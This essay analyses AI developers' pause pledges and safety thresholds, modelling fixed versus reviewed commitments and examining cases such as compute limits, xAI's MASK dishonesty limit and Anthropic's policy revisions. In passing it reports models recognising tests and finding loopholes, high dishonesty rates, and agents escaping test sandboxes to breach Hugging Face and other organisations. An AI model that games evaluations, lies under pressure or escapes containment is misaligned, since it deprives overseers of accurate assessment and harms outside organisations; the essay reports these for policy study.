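A developer has promised to pause if an AI model passes a certain test, and one has just passed it. With probability p, the threshold is well placed, the model is dangerous, and pausing is worth 100 to society as a whole, including the developer. Otherwise, the threshold is misplaced, the model is harmless, and pausing is worth −40. Carrying on is worth 0 in both cases.

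Under a fixed pledge the developer always pauses, which is worth on average

100p − 40(1 − p).

Under a freely revisable pledge, the developer learns whether the threshold is well placed before deciding whether to pause. It drops every misplaced pause, but it keeps a well-placed one only 30 per cent of the time because carrying on is so profitable. The pledge is therefore worth 30p.

Under a reviewed pledge, the developer needs a reviewer's permission to carry on. It asks whenever it would have dropped the pause if free, which means in every misplaced case and in 70 per cent of well-placed ones. The reviewer makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time. A well-placed pause goes ahead if the developer doesn't ask (30 per cent) or if it asks and she refuses (56 per cent). A misplaced one goes ahead only if she wrongly refuses, which costs 8 on average. The pledge is worth

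86p − 8(1 − p).

| Chance that the threshold is well placed (p) | Fixed | Freely revisable | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 39 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 21 | 57.8 |

At p = 0.5, a developer that can revise its pledge avoids an average loss of 20 from needless pauses, which is the option value. But it also abandons well-placed pauses worth 35, which is the loss from temptation. The pledge is therefore worth 15, down from 30 when it is fixed. With a reviewer, the developer keeps 16 of the 20 and loses only 7 of the 35, so the pledge is worth 39. A perfect decision-maker would achieve 50.

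Setting the formulas equal gives the points at which the ranking changes. The fixed pledge beats the freely revisable one when p is above 40/110, or about 0.36. Review beats free revision when p is above 8/64, or about 0.13, and beats the fixed pledge when p is below 32/46, or about 0.70. Review is therefore the best of the three when p is between those two values.

### What the reviewer should do with her findings

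Wrongly releasing the developer loses 100, and wrongly refusing loses 40. The reviewer should therefore refuse whenever she puts the chance that the threshold is well placed above 40/140, or about 29 per cent, even though this means sometimes refusing a request that is probably justified.

At p = 0.5, the threshold is well placed in 41 per cent of the cases that reach the reviewer. If her investigation suggests that it is misplaced, the chance that it is well placed drops to 15 per cent, and she should let the developer carry on. At p = 0.7, the chance after the same finding is 29.0 per cent, slightly above the 28.6 per cent limit for letting the developer carry on. She would then do better to refuse every request, which would turn the reviewed pledge into a fixed one.

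A reviewer who approves nearly every request adds little value. If she granted nine in ten regardless of merit, the reviewed pledge would be worth 16.5 at p = 0.5, compared with 15 for free revision.

Repeated requests can also weaken a reviewed pledge. Suppose a developer can ask again after a refusal, and the reviewer is 80 per cent accurate each time, independently of her earlier decisions. With two attempts, the reviewed pledge is worth 36.6 at p = 0.5. With four, it is worth 29.3, less than the fixed pledge, because a developer with a bad case will often get a mistaken approval eventually. Allowing new requests only with new evidence would reduce this problem.

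### A stricter judge, and the power to overrule her

Economists have studied a similar choice in monetary policy. A central bank can raise output for a while by letting inflation rise unexpectedly. But once people expect this, they get the inflation without the extra output. A zero-inflation rule would solve that problem but also stop the bank from responding to shocks.

Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can sometimes benefit from appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. This lowers inflation, but employment varies too much after large supply shocks. The ideal banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite weight. The result assumes that society can find such a person and will leave her in charge when her decisions become unpopular.

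In the worked example, the best reviewer would share the public's priorities, because nobody's earlier behaviour depends on how strict she is. But in the earlier example, the developer hired security engineers only if the chance of a pause after a missed deadline was above one half. At p = 0.5, the developer pauses in 53 per cent of cases under the reviewed pledge and in 15 per cent under the freely revisable one. A slightly more lenient reviewer could therefore bring the chance below one half, and the public would lose the engineers as well as some good pauses. This is a reason to choose a reviewer a little stricter than the public, as Rogoff recommends for central banks, but not one who would refuse every request.

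In Lohmann's (1992) version of Rogoff's arrangement, the government appoints a strict central banker but can overrule her at a cost. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes the result as a bank that responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones. In normal times the government leaves the banker alone, and in a crisis the threat of an override makes her more flexible.

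According to Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Lohmann showed that a central banker whom the government can overrule at a cost works better than an independent one it cannot overrule, whether the independent banker shares society's preferences or is stricter. But they find it implausible that the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling the banker, as Lohmann assumes. People must also believe that the government would overrule the banker only in a crisis. The UK Treasury, for example, may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert note that people are unlikely to agree on what those are, so a government could use the power when it merely found the Bank inconvenient.

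They instead propose a committee, which in their model has two members serving overlapping two-period terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others would like to use surprise inflation to raise output. A new member of the second type may vote for zero inflation at first to gain a reputation for toughness, but has less reason to do so when a shock is large. The committee is therefore fairly strict in normal times and more flexible in a crisis, without anyone having to define a crisis. Over a wide range of assumptions, it does better than either a zero-inflation rule or a single opportunistic banker.

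A panel that reviewed AI pledges might not behave like the flexible central banker, who wants a reputation for strictness because it makes a later surprise more effective. A lenient reviewer would need some other reason to want that reputation, such as hoping to be reappointed by people who valued strictness.

### When an exit fee works

A developer could also pay a fee to leave its pledge, with no reviewer involved. It would leave whenever it gained more than the fee. Write G₁ for its gain from leaving when the threshold is well placed and G₂ for its gain when the threshold is misplaced. A fee F makes it leave only when it should if

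G₁ < F < G₂.

Such a fee exists only if the developer gains more by leaving when the threshold is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose that a harmless AI model would earn its developer 40, so a needless pause forgoes 40. A dangerous model is more capable and would earn 90 but do 190 of harm, so pausing it is worth 100. If lawsuits and lost customers make the developer bear a tenth of the harm, it gains 71 from releasing the dangerous model and only 40 from releasing the harmless one. If the developer must pay a fee of 50 to leave its commitment to pause, it would pay to release the dangerous model but not the harmless one. With a fee below 40 it would release either model, and with a fee above 71 it would release neither.

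If the developer bore 40 per cent of the harm instead, it would gain only 14 from releasing the dangerous model, and a fee of 25 would work perfectly. At p = 0.5 the pledge would then be worth 50, more than with the reviewer, as long as the fee went to someone who could use it. With these figures, no fee works unless the developer bears at least 26 per cent of the harm.

Legal liability could bring this about for moderate accidents. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability and exit fees are least reliable for the largest disasters. The developer also has a strong incentive to mislead whoever sets the fee about how much it would gain from exiting.

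### A minimum with freedom above it

A pledge could also set a minimum, such as a one-month pause, and let the developer decide whether to go beyond it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies when a minimum of this kind is the best commitment.

They consider a person who is planning how much to save. She will learn later how much she needs to spend now, and nobody else will be able to check. She also knows that she will then be tempted to spend too much. Write c for spending, k for saving and θ for her need to spend. When she plans, she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. When the time comes, she will maximise

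θU(c) + βW(k),

where β is less than 1. A smaller β means a stronger temptation. She behaves as if her need were θ/β, so if β is 0.8, she acts as if every need were 25 per cent greater than it is.

Suppose that her need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. If it is above 1.2, she will spend as if it were above 1.5, which would be too much in any circumstances. She gains nothing from being free to do that. Amador and colleagues prove that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of saving, provided that there is a limit to how great the need can be. The minimum starts to bind at the need θₚ for which

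θₚ/β = the average of all needs at or above θₚ.

In this example θₚ is 1, so she chooses freely in half of all cases and saves the minimum in the rest. If β rose to 0.9, she would choose freely in 73 per cent of cases. If it fell to 0.6, she would do so in 14 per cent, and at 0.5 or below she would never choose freely.

Setting a minimum and leaving complete freedom above it is the best commitment only if it is also true that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises to θₚ, where F(θ) is the share of needs below θ and f(θ) is the density of needs at θ. Roughly, greater needs must not become rare too suddenly. If they do, she can gain by also ruling out some of the choices above the minimum.

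The case with two possible needs is closer to the pledge in the worked example, where the threshold is either right or wrong. With two possible needs, a single fixed choice is best if β is no greater than the smaller need divided by the larger. If the larger need is 25 per cent greater than the smaller, for example, freedom has no value when β is 0.8 or less. Similarly, a developer's freedom has little value if the temptation to carry on is as strong as any good reason to do so.

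These results depend on nobody else being able to verify the need. If an outsider could verify it, the person could make her commitment depend on it and avoid the temptation entirely. Amador and colleagues also assume that a greater need makes spending more attractive to her both when she plans and when she is tempted. A developer may not meet that condition. In the fee example, the developer most wanted to leave its pledge when leaving was most harmful.

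*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sets out an older and simpler result about an expert who always wants to go further than she should. The right action lies between 0 and 1, and she wants to exceed it by μ. If μ is below one half, the best rule is to let her choose any action up to a cap of 1 − μ. If μ is larger, the best rule is to ignore her and always take the action 1/2. At μ = 0.25, the average loss under the cap is half what it would be if she were ignored.

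*Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, by Halac and Yared, combines a cap with a reviewer. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the expert choose any action up to the cap or, when the cap constrains her enough, request an audit and take the right action. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only intermediate actions. This supports the reviewed pledge, but the paper assumes that an audit always finds the truth, while the reviewer in the worked example makes mistakes and costs nothing. At p = 0.5, review beats the fixed pledge by 9, so it would not be worthwhile if its average cost exceeded 9.

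### What the example leaves out

The 100 assigned to a well-placed pause could represent a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 10,000. If the possible loss were ten times as large, a well-placed pause would be worth 1,000, and the fixed pledge would be the best of the three whenever p was above about 0.19. At p = 0.5, the fixed pledge would be worth 480, compared with 426 for the reviewed pledge and 150 for the freely revisable one. The reviewed pledge would match the fixed one only if the reviewer were about 95 per cent accurate. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason for a fixed pledge, unless the reviewer is very good or becomes much more cautious as the stakes rise. The reason is stronger if the loss is irreversible.

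The example also covers only thresholds that cause needless pauses. A misplaced threshold can instead trigger a pause too late, or not at all, while a dangerous AI model goes on sale. A fixed pledge provides no way to correct such a threshold, though the developer can still pause sooner than it promised.

Rivals could make a pause worth less. Suppose a rival would probably release a similar AI model, so a well-placed pause is worth only 50. Suppose also that losing the lead raises the harm from a misplaced pause to 60. At p = 0.5, the fixed pledge would be worth −5, so the public would be better off without it. The freely revisable pledge would be worth 7.5 and the reviewed pledge 15.5. But if a pause led rivals to stop too, it could be worth much more than 100.

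A developer may also use the same test for several generations of AI models, and a test that measures the wrong thing this year will probably do so next year. In work on government budgets, Halac and Yared extend the approach of Amador and colleagues to shocks that persist from one period to the next. Persistence would make a fixed pledge with a bad threshold more harmful, since the developer would have to make the same needless pause repeatedly.

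Nobody can supply a reliable value for p either. For a single decision, someone who thinks that 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely can use 0.5. Someone who cannot form that opinion can compare the pledges by the most each could fall short of the best of the three. The fixed pledge could fall short by up to 40, if the threshold is certainly wrong, and the freely revisable one by up to 70, if the threshold is certainly right. The reviewed pledge never falls short by more than 14. That is a good reason to prefer it when p is unknown, but this advantage depends on the reviewer's accuracy, which may also be uncertain.

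*Delegation without Priors* (2026) looks for the best way to give a biased agent some freedom when nobody can put probabilities on the facts. The best rule has a default action and sometimes also allows a range of other actions, separated from the default by a gap. The size of the range is random. If the agent's bias is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this rule has a loss of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 if the agent is left free. In one version, the agent asks for freedom and then learns whether the request is granted. This resembles a reviewed pledge, except that a lottery decides on the request. A lottery over a dangerous AI model would be hard to defend in public, but the result suggests that a default with limited exceptions can be sensible even without good probability estimates.

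### What would settle the choice

With the original payoffs, the choice depends on p, how often a free developer keeps a well-placed pause, and how accurate the reviewer is. The table gives the values at which the ranking changes. The last column assumes, as before, that a free developer keeps 30 per cent of well-placed pauses.

| p | Share of well-placed pauses a free developer must keep to match a fixed pledge | Accuracy a reviewer needs to match the better of the other two pledges |
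|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 94% |

The more reliable the threshold, the larger the share of well-placed pauses a developer must keep to justify letting it revise its pledge freely. A reviewer is easiest to justify when p is about 0.36, because the fixed and freely revisable pledges are then equally good and any reviewer who is right more than half the time would improve on both. At p = 0.5, a developer that kept more than 90 per cent of well-placed pauses would do better without the 80 per cent accurate reviewer.

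## How often safety thresholds turn out to be wrong

The worked example leaves p, the chance that a threshold is well placed, as an unknown. Nobody has counted how often real thresholds prove right, and hardly any are more than three years old. But several have already been applied to AI models that their writers did not foresee. Some triggered too early or too late, and some measured the wrong thing. Others required a safeguard that nobody could build, and at least one serious danger had no threshold.

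### Training computation

The simplest thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure President Biden used in an October 2023 executive order.

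Legislators chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because more computation had usually produced more capable models. In 2023, the thresholds also covered very few models. By most estimates, training GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no known model had reached 10²⁶.

Developers have since found other ways to improve their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains increasingly come after the initial training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks or let it do more computation while it works out an answer. Both laws count later rounds of training towards their totals, but not the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions.

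Epoch AI (September 2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, although it was the stronger model. OpenAI had gained more from training a smaller model further than it would have from building a larger one. A training computation threshold set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more computation again, so training computation may have become a less reliable measure of capability only temporarily.

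Training has also become more efficient. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces in its training text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave figures of 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for its V3 model, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the view that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation, while large numbers of other models had probably passed the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, to the reasons why computation has become a poor guide.

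The EU's threshold can therefore be too high for one purpose and too low for another. Suppose that improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 3.7 × 10²³, so a threshold meant to cover models with that ability would be 27 times too high. But the leading developers would also have built much larger models by then, so a threshold meant to cover only the leaders would be too low. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is an argument for raising the threshold.

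The European Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

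The EU's procedure for changing its threshold for "systemic" AI models is easy, but it has not led to a quick correction. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Bengio also supported a revision, and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. In October the Commission's research arm published six studies, one of them on computation thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). An internal note on the Commission's work for 2026 mentioned a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected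 tens of models to pass the threshold within months and Bertuzzi (2026) called it outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

If the threshold is too high, the EU can partly compensate because the Commission may designate a model below it, based on factors such as the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles. Errors in either direction also do less harm than they would under a pledge to pause, because a developer whose model passes the threshold must assess and report on it but may continue developing it.

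### Biological capability

Thresholds for biological weapons track the danger more closely, but it is harder to tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that its newest model would give a novice little help with such weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards that year after tests failed to rule out that their models could help novices in this way. Nine months after Anthropic's decision, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort.

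Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came closer than earlier work to testing the question directly. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

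So few people finished that this result is weak evidence in either direction. Even if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. In a secondary analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

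The trial cannot show how much later models would help. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August 2026, reports a score of 67.4 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. A year earlier, xAI had reported that human experts scored 22.1 per cent on the test. The novices' results suggest that such scores exaggerate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the gap has stayed the same.

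It is therefore still unclear whether Anthropic activated the safeguards too early. A mistake would have done the company fairly little harm, since it could keep selling the model. In the worked example, a needless pause meant a loss of 40. Suppose a needless safeguard means a loss of only 2, while a well-placed one is still worth 100. A fixed pledge to adopt the safeguard would then beat a freely revisable one whenever p, the chance that the threshold is right, was above about 3 per cent. Even if a developer free to revise its pledge kept nine in ten well-placed safeguards, rather than three in ten, p would only have to be above 17 per cent. So it can be worth committing in advance to a safeguard that does little harm when it is needless, even if its threshold is probably wrong.

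### Security that nobody can yet provide

The capability thresholds at the next level of Anthropic's old policy may have been sensible, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to prepare the required security against state-backed thieves in time.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional criminals who take whatever is easy to steal. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state agencies, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

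A promise to keep out "state-backed attackers" could mean either SL4 or SL5, so even the developer making it may not know whether it is hard or impossible to keep. If it means SL5, a fixed pledge would require a pause of unknown length as soon as a model crossed the threshold. If the theft of such a model could cause a catastrophe, perhaps the developer should pause until it can protect the model. But its board should understand that it is promising to pause, not just to hire more security engineers.

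xAI has moved towards a promise that it can always keep. In August 2025 it claimed security good enough to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". Its framework of June 2026 instead promises a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the likely attackers, states included, and a review of that goal at least once a year. Changes in technology will hardly make this commitment obsolete. On the other hand, it does not tell outsiders which of those attackers xAI could actually keep out.

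### Benchmarks

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would release a system only if the system had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK tests a model by putting the same question to it neutrally and then under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

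Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledged elsewhere in the card that they could. The card did not mention the limit. xAI also suspected that its safety training had raised the rate by teaching the model to answer every question that showed no clear criminal intent.

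The framework makes no exception to the limit for coding models. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* therefore treats the release as a breach, and adds that xAI did not report whether the model met a second limit, on answering dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that coding models may be riskier, because people let them act on their own. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

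Later models scored very close to the limit, until xAI changed the test.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The Grok 4 Fast figures come from Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and the Grok 4.1 figure comes from Gallagher. Grok 4 Fast was above or below the limit depending on whether the user let it reason before answering. xAI's revised test no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The newer models may also be more honest, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from the new scoring. But if the old scoring counted much role-play as lying, the limit never measured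 what xAI intended.

The blog post that accused xAI of a breach also argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Both criticisms can be right. A commitment that xAI could not change would have held back the coding model, but it would also have tied later releases to a poor test. xAI (2025) repeated the limit unchanged in December. By June, xAI (2026) had replaced it with a promise to proceed if the company judged the risks acceptable, and gave no number. In August the company wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June framework gives no figures for those thresholds either, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

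A threshold may also depend on something the developer cannot measure. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. Gallagher reports that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous, though Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity. OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself over long periods, and that it had no robust way to assess that ability.

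Good measures can also become unreliable when models exceed the range they were designed to test. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. In 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a developer had promised to pause at 40 hours, nobody could have told whether the pause was due. METR had also corrected its statistical method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent correction would lower a model's time horizon from 12 hours to 9.6, putting it back below a ten-hour threshold even though the model hadn't changed.

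Test results may also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. xAI made the point about recognising tests in its 2025 framework. If a model showed less ability in tests than in ordinary use, even a threshold set at the right score would trigger too late.

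### Dangers without a threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies then paused some of their work.

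Most thresholds for cyberattacks depend on how much damage an attacker could do with a model. METR's template for developers sets the unacceptable level at a model that can carry out attacks as sophisticated and large-scale as a state's, at no more than the cost of human experts. Developers test whether a model has reached that level, and the intrusions happened during tests. OpenAI had given a model its "high" rating for cybersecurity five months earlier, so the problem was not a missing capability threshold.

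xAI's framework, which took effect less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, relies on testing agents "in controlled sandboxes", closed environments from which they should not be able to reach real systems. It sets no threshold for an agent that gets out. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework, does cover cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it applies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into a company and did $10 million of damage would fall far short of that.

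None of these documents contained a threshold for intrusions by agents under test, though one would have been easy to write. For example, a developer could have promised to stop all similar tests if an agent reached any outside system, and to restart them only after an independent review. The trigger would have been an event rather than a score, so setting it would not have required a forecast of the model's abilities. But somebody would still have had to think of the danger, and the developers trusted their sandboxes to contain the agents.

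More general duties did not require that foresight. xAI's framework lists "a serious incident" among the events that may prompt a new evaluation, whatever the cause. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models that it uses only internally, so the company can describe such failures there even if no threshold covers them.

### Which commitments last

We can't estimate p from these cases, because people write more about thresholds that fail than about those that work, and nobody knows which kind the ASL-3 safeguards were. The cases are slightly better evidence of how quickly numbers go out of date. xAI's limit disappeared within about ten months. Critics called the EU's figure outdated less than two years after negotiators had agreed on it, and before its enforcement had begun. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they make it plausible that a numerical threshold goes wrong about once every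 two years. At that rate, renewing a pledge every 8.5 to 18 months was best in the earlier calculation.

Commitments to specific safeguards can turn out just as badly. SL5 may remain unachievable for years, and a particular filter or limit on outgoing data may become useless as soon as attackers find a way around it.

Duties to test, report and submit to review, like the risk assessments that Amodei proposes, hold up better over time. Even if the EU's figure is wrong, it only determines which developers have to assess their models, and the assessment is still useful. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it gave companies more time to meet some other rules but did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

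These duties still leave room for evasion. Under its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first pointed to those for the older model, and later said the company had done additional ones. A rule requiring tests at fixed intervals, or before every release, would have left less doubt about whether new tests were due.

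A company can publish a bad result and carry on, as xAI did when it reported a 71.9 per cent dishonesty rate and dismissed it in the same paragraph. But critics could accuse xAI of breaking its limit only because it had published the score. The duty to report was useful even though the limit was probably a poor one, which is a reason to make the duty hard to change and leave the limit easier to correct.

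## What developers have done when free to revise their pledges

In the worked example, if a threshold has an even chance of being right, a fixed pledge is better than a freely revisable one when the developer would carry out less than 60 per cent of the warranted pauses by choice. Nobody has measured that share for a real company. But developers have published revisions to their pledges over several years, and in 2026 some developers stopped work that no pledge required them to stop.

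### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of the table comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The entry for version 3.0 also draws on Williams and Freund.

| Version | Loosened or dropped | Tightened or added | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None | Pause if safeguards are not ready; fixed tests with a sixfold safety margin | First version |
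| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-copying test no longer triggers stronger safeguards; up to six months between full tests, not three; no fixed tests or margin | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left less time for thorough work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
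| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None | Theft by a few insiders adds little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause pledge; future security against states; lower AI research threshold | Risk Reports; Roadmap; effort to match rivals' better safeguards | Overall risk depends on every developer |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may still pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
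| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Mixed: new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed | Closer fit to the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff, not all cleared staff; AI research threshold excludes steady progress | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | Some information is too sensitive to share widely; the threshold was hard to define |

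For thirteen months, a model that reached the 50 per cent threshold on Anthropic's test for early signs that it could copy itself would have triggered stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3. Reaching the threshold would now lead to further tests and faster preparation. If Anthropic was right, this is how a revisable pledge should work, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own judgement.

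That October, Anthropic also reported four lapses in its first year under the policy. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified tasks without amending the policy. Some tests lacked standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one field were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses had added little risk. It began tracking the missing techniques, but in the other three cases the new policy allowed what staff had done. Relaxing a rule after breaking it may be sensible if the rule was poor, and Anthropic says the short interval between tests had made them worse.

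It can be hard to tell whether a revision loosens or tightens a pledge. In May 2026 Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under what appears to be the older wording, which is still in the company's Roadmap, a model met the threshold if it gave significant help to a well-funded team, but only weapons far worse than COVID-19 counted. A model now has to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but weapons comparable to COVID-19 also count. A given model might therefore cross either threshold first.

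### Promises dropped shortly before they applied

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the level above ASL-3, including tests for early warning signs, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025. On 14 May it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky describes a disagreement among staff, which this decision settled in favour of the easier standard. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

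Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the missing definition on the day of the release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later said it had thresholds for the next level, though these lacked the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the main summary of revisions on its website.

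Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a much higher one for AI research.

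Although Anthropic gave up the threshold as a trigger, it still did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 on the same day as its warning.

These dates fit the suspicion that a developer loosens a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. But a company also studies a rule most closely when it is about to apply it, so it would tend to find honest mistakes then too. Still, an impartial review should sometimes find that a rule is too lax, and in all three cases the requirement that was about to apply became easier or was dropped. Three cases from one company are a small sample, and Anthropic kept the larger promise in May 2025, when it could have lowered the ASL-3 standard much further or argued that its model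 did not need it.

### What replaced the pause pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

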